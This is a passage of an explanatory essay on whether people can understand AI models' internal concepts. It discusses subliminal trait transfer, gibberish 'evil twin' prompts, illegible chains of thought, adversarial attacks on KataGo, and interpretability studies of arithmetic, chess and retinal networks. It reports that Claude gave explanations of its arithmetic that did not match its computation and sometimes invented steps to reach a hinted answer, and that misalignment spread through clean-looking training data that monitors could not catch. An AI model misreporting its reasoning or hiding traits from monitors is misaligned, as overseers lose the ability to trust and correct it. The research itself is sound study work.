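Testers can miss a trait if they don't know which question to ask. Someone who tested the French-speaking student only with male names would find nothing wrong. The trait can also change as it passes from teacher to student. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher one of 30 colours, animals or cities as a favourite and measured how much each possible answer gained in the student. In 75 percent of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could increase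 its student's preference for green more than for emerald. Amjith and colleagues found that students of a teacher that hated cats named the cat as an animal they loved in 39 percent of answers, almost as often as students of a teacher that loved cats. Testers should therefore look for changes across related answers, including ones the teacher would have rejected.

A developer can also ask where the data came from. The *Nature* version of Cloud and colleagues' paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, suggests that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and training data as well as behaviour. If the model that generated the data is related to the student and nobody has tested it for bad behaviour, clean-looking text is little reassurance. Using an unrelated model greatly reduces the risk, but Tang and colleagues' results suggest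 that some risk remains. Developers can also ask where the models they use as judges came from, since traits can pass through judges' scores too.

### Prompts that look like gibberish

A prompt can be unreadable too. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) collected 100 of a model's responses to an ordinary prompt, then searched for an "evil twin", another string of tokens that made those responses as likely as possible. For "Describe the star formation process", the search produced a jumble of word fragments in two alphabets that ended "of stars efect".

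The twins often reproduced the original prompt's responses better than a sensible paraphrase did. Melamed and colleagues measured how much the responses to each prompt differed from responses to the original, with 0 meaning no difference. The jumble about stars scored 4.4, while GPT-4's attempt to reconstruct the prompt from the responses, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", scored 16.3. Twins made for one model also worked on others. GPT-4 judged that, of 100 twins tested, 75 got a fully faithful answer from Gemini Pro and 36 got one from Claude 3 Haiku.

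These strings can be partly explained. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied 208 unreadable ten-token prompts. They could delete at least one token from 73 percent of the prompts without changing the model's response. The last token mattered most, and it usually led naturally into the response. Some of the other tokens were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, and others were keywords loosely related to the subject. In one prompt, "Iran" could replace "Tehran".

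Rakotonirina and colleagues also marked by hand the tokens that seemed important to them. These tokens had a median of two workable substitutes, compared with a median of 15 for the tokens they thought replaceable. This suggests that people can understand strange prompts at least partly after some study. It doesn't show that anyone could predict what such a prompt will do, because the researchers had seen the model's response before marking the tokens.

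Models can both follow unreadable instructions and learn from them. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) replaced the instructions in a small training set with unreadable equivalents. Three models trained on this set won 47 to 52 percent of head-to-head comparisons against the same models trained on the normal instructions. Only the instructions changed, so the models may have learned partly from the answers.

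### Reasoning that people cannot follow

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of trouble. Training that rewards only the final answer does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found that the reasoning of several such models drifted into text that neither people nor monitoring models could follow, although the final answers were clear.

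It's uncertain how much the unreadable parts contribute to a model's answers. Jose found that models did worse when they had to answer from the readable parts alone, which suggests that the unreadable parts help. But when the same model tried a question repeatedly, its less readable attempts were not reliably better or worse. The strange text may be partly useful shorthand and partly a harmless by-product of training.

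An overseer can at least see that such reasoning is unreadable and decline to rely on it. The reasoning that Cloud and colleagues used as training data was readable, correct and apparently harmless, so an overseer would have had no similar reason to distrust it. Training on it still made the student misaligned.

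## Do models solve problems by rules no person would use?

A model can respond to features that people understand and still combine them in an unfamiliar way. Addition is a good test case because most people learned the usual method at school and can compare it with the model's.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 without writing down any steps. They built a stand-in for the model whose features are easier to label than its neurons, followed which features activated which others, and checked important links by changing features in the real model. They found two paths:

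- **Rough size.** Features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for "the sum is about 92".
- **Last digit.** Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

The closest number to the estimate of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model outputs 95. Like the model, many people know by heart that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The model's way of getting the tens digit is unfamiliar, because it uses the estimate and never carries a 1.

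The last-digit feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as when the model has to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count from 1959, so the answer is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the label describes what the feature does.

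### The model's own account

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced the sum in that conversation, they found the same two paths. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but learned to do sums separately, through training that rewarded correct predictions, so its explanations need not match its methods.

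The explanation describes a valid way to reach 95, but it is a poor guide to the mistakes the model might make. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59 but still gets 31 + 54 right, because that sum has nothing to carry. A model that combines an estimate with a last digit could get either sum wrong. If it estimated 36 + 59 as 101, it would answer 105, the closest number ending in 5.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of this research, describes a worse mismatch between Claude's explanations and its computation. When Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, its explanation sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to produce steps that led there.

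Good answers can also come with bad explanations in Go. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes a language model trained to play the game and comment on it. Strong amateur players judged its move predictions accurate in 96.5 percent of cases but its explanations correct in only 55.6 percent. The players checked the explanations against the board, so the figures don't show how the model chose its moves.

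### Hundreds of narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four other language models and found that they do arithmetic with what the paper calls a "bag of heuristics". Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raises the scores of certain answers. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180.

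A few such rules can together produce an exact answer even though each one fits many numbers. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 165, and a third to every number ending in 8. If all three neurons are active for 226 − 68, only the correct answer, 158, gets three points.

Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama3-8B needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, to do arithmetic nearly as well as it did with all of them. To test the rules they had assigned to neurons, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that fit the rule, and by less on other sums. The model could often still answer correctly because other rules also supported the right number.

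Sums that the model got wrong matched more of these neurons, on average, than sums it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from having too few rules for a sum. But the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total for the wrong sums. An overseer therefore couldn't predict which sums will fail from a list of the rules alone, and would also have to measure how strongly each rule acts.

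### Adding by rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized language models add numbers by a neater method. The method is easiest to understand in modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found a trigonometric method in small networks trained only on modular addition.

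To add 9 and 5 on a twelve-hour clock, one can turn each number into an angle, with 30 degrees for each hour. The angles are 270 and 150 degrees, which add up to 420 degrees. That is one full turn and 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. A network can store each angle as a cosine and a sine and combine them using the identity

cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

together with a similar identity for the sine. It can then score each possible answer, with angle *γ*, by cos(*α* + *β* − *γ*). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *γ* points to the correct hour.

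A circle alone can't represent ordinary numbers, because they don't wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the language models they studied represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines circles with a straight line. If one turn covers ten numbers, the angle gives the last digit and the height gives the approximate size. Claude's two paths also calculate the last digit and the approximate size.

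Nikankin and colleagues think trigonometric features are only part of how language models do arithmetic. The two accounts could both be right, since a neuron that responds to results ending in 8 may be detecting a particular angle.

Researchers can analyze a network in more depth when it does only arithmetic. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) worked out the algorithms that a small network had learned for adding six-digit numbers. They then copied its weights into a larger network and trained that network mostly on subtraction. The larger network reused the copied parts for both addition and subtraction.

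### Orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them with gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's explanation.

They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a network to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then gave the network some further training on the force acting on each planet. A learner that already relied on Newtonian mechanics should need few examples, because Newton's law makes the force a simple function of the two masses and the distance between them:

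*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The network's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to see what law the predictions implied. Five samples of the predictions produced five different formulas, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of them didn't contain the distance.

As a control, the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples, so the search can find the law when the predictions follow it.

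All five samples came from the same retrained network, so the formulas don't show that it contains five strange laws of gravity. Probably no short formula fits its force predictions well, and the search returned whatever combination of sines, cosines and other permitted functions fitted each sample best. The formulas also describe what the network did when predicting forces, which may differ from how it predicts orbits. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their test needs someone to propose a theory first. It can show that a network doesn't extrapolate according to Newton's theory, but not what the network does instead.

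Researchers got closer to an answer with the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves, then trained the same networks to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seem to track just enough of the board to determine which moves are legal. No human player would look at a board that way, but the method is easy to describe.

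### A network that works like Kepler

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the orbit result on how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, and nothing told the network which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues trained simpler models on one planet at a time, using ordinary numerical coordinates, and varied how many past positions the models could use. They then measured how accurately a weighted sum of the activations could recover the force and the shape of the ellipse:

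| Past positions available | *R*² for force | *R*² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's laws explain why two positions can be enough. Over a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

*r*ₙₑₓₜ ≈ 2*r*ₙₒw − *r*ₗₐₛₜ + *a*(Δ*t*)²

where *a* is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the sun. A model that has only two positions needs something like *a* to predict the bend. A model that has a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, and the models with longer histories did predict more accurately.

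A network that fails the Newton test may therefore be using a rule that people wrote down 400 years ago. This is not certain, because activations can contain information that a network doesn't use, as the X-ray studies showed. Liu and colleagues also studied their own simplified models, so the original network's method remains unknown.

### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a freely available program, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

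KataGo learned by playing against itself. The attacking program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and used that copy's network to predict its replies. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained the attacker again.

The program behind the second attack loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, more than enough for superhuman play. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

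People can describe this strategy. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the strategy from records of the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since used similar attacks to beat several other leading programs.

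### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from positions with encircled groups. The program soon learned to beat the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions by training new attackers against them. They also tried two defenses of their own. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board more directly.

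| Defending program | New attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Encirclement | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Encirclement with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Encirclement, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Encirclement, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
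| Vision transformer | Encirclement | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4 percent of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. According to FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board*, the attack that beat the December 2023 version in 65 percent of games won 27 percent when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. But the separately trained attacker needed less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train its opponent, so an attacker could still find a weakness with relatively little computing power.

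The encirclements look much alike to a person, and Tseng and colleagues say that a novice could easily learn to defend against them. The trained networks learned to handle the encirclements they had seen but not the next variation, so being able to describe the defect has not been enough to remove it.

A commenter in the forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* wondered whether KataGo has a vast number of errors or just one or two bugs that more training could remove. The evidence so far falls somewhere in between. Most of the reliable attacks use encirclement, but the gift attack exploits a different mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

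### Unfamiliar rules that people can describe

These cases show that people can describe some rules no person would use, once someone has studied them. But people may be able to describe what a system does without knowing how it does it.

Researchers can describe KataGo's mistake in Go well enough to cause it on purpose, but they only partly know its source inside the network. Wang and colleagues compared two boards that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete on one and open on the other. KataGo's activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few groups of neurons responded very differently. Training against the attack changed the same groups. These findings show which neurons to study, but not what rule the network uses to judge whether a ring is safe. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design leads it to learn a local rule that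 fails on large groups of stones. The vision transformer has the same weakness, so the convolutional design can't be the whole explanation.

Researchers know more about how models do arithmetic, but the descriptions are still incomplete. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to a named rule and found no clear pattern in the others they inspected. They counted a match when the inputs that activated a neuron overlapped enough with those the rule predicted, so a matched rule might not describe the neuron exactly. They also chose the categories themselves, and warn that this may impose human ideas on the models.

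Nobody has yet described the rule that the original orbit network uses. The same is true of the deeper layers of a chess-playing network that Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They detected familiar chess concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy in early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in deep ones. The drop shows that the concepts become harder to read out, but not what the network uses in their place.

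Even a successful description can take a lot of work. Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the paths behind one answer to a prompt of a few dozen words, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In Go, most of the effort went into finding the mistake. Training the encircling attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to practise and analyse games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness.

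## Can people be taught the concepts they lack?

Kellin Pelrine learned how to beat KataGo by studying games that another program had played. People might be able to learn other unfamiliar concepts from machines in the same way. Researchers have tried this with photographs of the eye, with chess and with language models.

### Telling men's eyes from women's

Eye specialists did not know that photographs of the retina reveal a patient's sex until Poplin and colleagues reported in 2018 that a network could identify it with an AUC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, objected that nobody had reproduced the result. Another network, described in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then reached an AUC of 0.93. It correctly identified sex in 86.5 percent of photographs from the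 collection it was trained on and 78.6 percent of those from an eye clinic.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out what such a network sees and then teach it to doctors. They worked in four stages:

1. They trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes, so that it could not rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. On new photographs, its AUC was 0.73 for a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 for a public collection.
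2. They studied saliency maps, along with photographs that an algorithm had altered to look more male or more female to the network. The "male" versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. From these pictures the researchers drew up 14 hypotheses about differences that a computer could measure.
3. They tested the hypotheses on 100 photographs that had played no part in training. Nine of the differences were statistically significant.
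4. They tested those nine on another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of tests. Five were still significant.

The five surviving hypotheses are that men's retinal vessels have more branches, more branching points and a greater total length than women's, that they cover more of the upper quarter of the retina on the side nearest the temple, and that the area around the optic disc is darker in men.

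The fourth stage was essential. In the first test, men's optic discs were larger by 0.71 standard deviations, but in the second the difference shrank to 0.12 and was no longer significant. The difference in the number of branches persisted, but fell from 1.07 to 0.27 standard deviations.

Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with retinal photographs. Participants saw 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and picked the man's. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback, and took the test again. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6 to 65.9 percent and the others' from 52.0 to 66.2 percent.

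Years of experience looking at retinas made no difference. Delavari and colleagues compare this result with a study of determining the sex of day-old chicks, a skill that was thought to take long experience. After researchers identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, the novices did about as well as professionals. Finding such a feature may be harder than learning to use it.

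### How much of the signal do the words capture?

The ophthalmologists' improvement has an effect size of *d* = 2.63, which is very large by the usual standards, but this doesn't mean they became good at the task. The effect size compares the average gain with the spread of scores between people, and the ophthalmologists' scores were close together.

Accuracy is more informative here, and it is easy to compare with the networks' results. An AUC is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, which is also what the participants had to do:

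| | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before training | 51.6% |
| Ophthalmologists after training | 65.9% |
| Delavari and colleagues' network, Vancouver photographs | 72.8% |
| Poplin and colleagues' network | 97% |

The tests used different photographs, so small differences between their results mean little. Delavari and colleagues consider their participants to have done about as well as their network, and suggest that people may have absorbed everything the researchers had learned from it. But their network was weak because it was trained on only 3,306 photographs, compared with about 1.8 million for Poplin and colleagues' network. If the scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, 65.9 percent corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between the two averages, and 97 percent to about 2.7.

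The participants' eyesight probably didn't limit their scores. The five differences measured in the final test ranged from 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations. If they were independent, a computer that measured all five perfectly would rank about 65 percent of pairs correctly. The true figure is probably lower, since an eye with more branches usually has more branching points. People who had learned the descriptions therefore did about as well as the descriptions allow, and the descriptions leave out most of what the best network detects.

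It is also unclear whether the network uses these five features. The last two stages show that men's and women's eyes differ in these ways, but not that changing the features would change the network's answer. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind these predictions as elusive. Nobody has even a partial list of features for the cue that reveals race in chest X-rays.

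### Finding chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the system for concepts that human players lack. They had no list of such concepts to work from, so they started with AlphaZero's choices.

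Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and searched for a direction *v* in its activations such that

*v · zₜ⁺* > *v · zₜ⁻* at every step *t*

Here *zₜ⁺* is the activations *t* moves into the continuation AlphaZero prefers, and *zₜ⁻* is the activations at the same point in a rejected one. The condition means that whatever *v* measures, there is more of it in the preferred continuation. Many directions can meet this condition, so the search minimises the sum of the entries' absolute values, which favours directions with few non-zero entries.

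Many directions found this way stand for ideas that players already know, or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore used two filters.

The first stage tested whether each concept could be taught to a neural network. For each direction, the researchers collected other positions in which it also separated the preferred continuation from a rejected one. As the student, they used the latest saved earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the finished program in fewer than 20 percent of those positions. They trained the student to match the finished program on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. To check that it was learning the particular concept, they compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

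The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They then tried to rebuild each candidate *v* as a weighted sum of *k* of these directions:

novelty = error using *k* directions from human games − error using *k* directions from AlphaZero's games

A candidate passed only if its score was above zero for every value of *k* tested. This filter removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, so out of every 1,000 original directions, about 17 passed both filters. A positive score means an idea is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games, but some human player may still have had the idea.

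### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

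| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players improved from 25 to 47 percent. After the lesson, they did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

This is encouraging, but the study was small and had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have just prompted the players to look for strange moves, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. A group taught with random puzzles from AlphaZero's games would have helped settle the question, and the researchers had used that comparison for the neural network.

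The study also doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed the teachability filter. The 97.6 percent that failed it aren't necessarily unteachable. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the requirement that the student rarely agree with the finished program, so some candidates may have been dropped because every saved version had already learned them. A concept that a neural network can't learn from a few examples might still be easy for a person to learn, and the reverse is also possible.

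In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose a natural move that brings a bishop to a good square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to make a threat that provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn leaves the opponent's king exposed, so AlphaZero can later sacrifice its queen and still come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

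Schut and colleagues describe this concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals. That description could fit a lot of good chess, and nobody could use it to find the bishop move. They warn that their explanations may not fully capture the concepts. The grandmaster seems to have learned something from the examples that is missing from the description. It would fully qualify as a human concept only if the grandmaster could also teach it to another player, which the study did not test.

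### Giving a language model a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued in a position paper that people need new words to talk about what AI models represent. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but precise enough to convey something existing words do not. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, put a version of this into practice with Google's small language model Gemma-3-4B-IT.

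A language model first looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added one new token to the table and initially gave it the embedding of an unrelated word. They then wrote requests such as "How do I get promoted?" followed by "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new token. They paired each request with one response that showed the desired quality, such as flattery, and one ordinary response. Training made the first kind of response more likely by changing only the new token's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses that token.

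The researchers then asked the model what the word meant. For a word trained on deliberately wrong answers, the model described responses with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although it had never seen a definition of the word. They call this self-verbalization.

A model can easily make up such a description, so they checked it with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the request with the description and measured whether the model's behaviour changed in the same way. The longer descriptions came from a 12-question interview with the model, which a second, stronger model condensed into an instruction. They also tried one-word synonyms that the model had suggested. In the table, 0 percent means the model's ordinary behaviour and 100 percent means as much of the quality as in the training examples:

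| Quality | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The descriptions often work well, but they failed for the habit of using "like". A person could describe this habit in half a sentence, and the model had learned it perfectly, yet the model's description reproduced only a third of it. Even a third may overstate how well the description worked, because Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the second model copied the frequent use of "like" in the interview answers rather than relying on the first model's description of the habit.

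A high score doesn't guarantee a good description either. The description for wrong answers scored 127 percent, but it was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with a random word or string of characters. The test measured only how wrong the answers were, so it could not distinguish a plausible false answer from gibberish.

### An answer that is "lack"

Some of the synonyms make no sense to people but work on models. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word that produced single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for ten synonyms, one of which was "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's recipe for tiramisu included the line "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat.", and its answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

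The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model that had never encountered the new token, reducing the median length of its answers from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. Both models come from Google, so their training may have given both this association. Testing other companies' models would show whether they share it.

"Lack" is an ordinary English word, so an overseer who read it in a prompt would assume they understood it. That makes its unusual meaning harder to notice than the unreadable "evil twin" prompts, which look suspicious. But the behaviour is easy to describe, so once someone has run the test, anyone can learn that "lack" means "brief" to these models.

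The model's odd synonyms for a word may partly reflect the embedding the word started from rather than a strange concept added by training. The words for wrong answers and for frequent use of "like" both started from the embedding of "single". The model's synonyms for the first were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini", and its synonyms for the second included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated".

### Words for qualities that people can't describe

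In most of these experiments, people chose a concept and taught it to the model, but an overseer needs to learn concepts from the model. The closest test of this used responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than its usual answer, a quality that has an exact numerical definition but no obvious description in words. A new word trained on such responses produced the quality 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 28.1 percent for a few examples in the prompt.

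So people can use a word to ask for a quality they can't recognise themselves. This is useful for controlling a model, but it doesn't make the quality legible, because they still can't predict which responses will have it. Overseers also need examples of a defect to train a word for it and ask the model about it, so they can't use the method on defects they haven't noticed yet. And passing the plug-in test shows only that a description influences the model. Research on eliciting latent knowledge has a much more demanding aim, which is for the model to report all its knowledge honestly.

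### Will machine concepts resemble human ones?

How often people will need such lessons depends on how much machine concepts differ from human ones. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has argued for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world itself favours certain concepts. Predicting the pressure of a gas, for example, requires its temperature, volume and amount, but not the position of every molecule. Any learner with limited memory therefore has a reason to keep those few quantities and discard the rest. If most useful concepts are like this, people and machines should arrive at many of the same ones.

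In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the related proposal that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared picture of the world, because accurate models of one world must have a lot in common. Among other evidence, they found that better language models agreed more with vision models about which items are similar. But the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the embeddings of different text models without any matched examples, which would be hard if the models organised meaning in unrelated ways.

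Chess provides evidence that machine concepts can also resemble human ones. AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its activations and human chess concepts. Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues (2026) concluded that people can describe many neurons in ordinary networks.

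Chess also provides some evidence for foreign concepts. In the network that Lomasov and colleagues studied in 2025, human concepts were much harder to read from the deeper layers, even though those layers are responsible for its better play. Schut and colleagues found that in one of AlphaZero's late layers, its own games varied in 8,269 independent directions and grandmasters' games in 7,857. The boards themselves varied in slightly fewer directions in AlphaZero's games than in the grandmasters', so a greater variety of positions doesn't explain the gap. The extra directions might still be unimportant, since the count treats tiny and large variations alike.

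These findings conflict less than they seem to, because testing for human concepts can show that a network has them, but not what else it has. AlphaZero could represent every idea in a chess textbook and still have others. The concepts taught to the grandmasters may show how, since they mostly combine familiar ideas, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing a piece, in situations where people would not think to use them. Schut and colleagues speculate that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero is less bound by such rules and gives less weight to how many pieces it has. On this view, people and machines can share most of their basic concepts and still apply them in different situations.

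Huh and colleagues mainly compared networks with one another, not with people. Different networks can learn the same features even when people can't see them, as image classifiers do with faint, non-robust patterns. Convergence of this kind would make models easier to compare without making them easier for people to understand.

How much networks converge seems to depend on the data. Stevinson and colleagues' small networks arranged their features in similar ways when the data were strongly correlated, but not when the inputs were independent. This fits the idea that structure in the world shapes what a learner represents, but it also suggests that learners' representations can differ more where the data have less structure.

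The natural abstraction argument may be weakest for defects. It applies best to quantities that are useful for many purposes and in many places, such as temperature. A shortcut like the look of one clinic's X-ray machine is useful mainly for predicting the labels in one training set, so other learners have little reason to develop a concept of it. Even if people and machines come to share most of their important concepts, they might not share the features behind a model's mistakes.

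## Can explanations catch a defect that nobody can name?

If people lack the concept behind a model's mistakes, an explanation of the model may not reveal those mistakes either. Ilyas and colleagues make this argument about image classifiers that rely partly on non-robust features, which are faint patterns people can't see. A faithful explanation of such a classifier has to include those patterns, so people won't understand it. An explanation limited to features people recognize, such as ears and tails, is easy to understand but leaves out part of what determines the answer.

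Some methods favour explanations that look sensible to people, but this doesn't solve the problem. Ilyas and colleagues object that such methods hide features the classifier uses. They conclude that developers would have to build human preferences into training, so that the model learns features people recognise.

### Explaining without naming

The argument holds for complete explanations, but an incomplete one is often enough for an overseer. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph 5 points for "frog" and 4 for "dog", so it answers "frog". Researchers find that the features they can identify contribute 1 point to "frog" and all 4 points to "dog". The other 4 points for "frog" come from something they can't describe. The overseer now knows that the classifier would answer "dog" without the unexplained part. This explanation is faithful and meaningful but incomplete.

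The method that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace Claude's addition represents a remainder of this kind with "error nodes", which stand for whatever the labelled features leave out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that 39 percent of the weighted influence on one 18-layer model's output ran through error nodes. A large remainder is a reason for caution, but almost every explanation has one, so an overseer can't reject every answer that depends on one.

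An explanation can also point to a place in the input. That is enough to identify a visible shortcut, such as a chest drain in an X-ray, but it didn't isolate the cue that reveals a patient's race.

Comparing the model with an earlier version of itself may be more useful. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They tried this on models with hidden triggers, misaligned models, and models that had picked up traits through subliminal learning. An auditor can examine the changed neurons as well as the training data.

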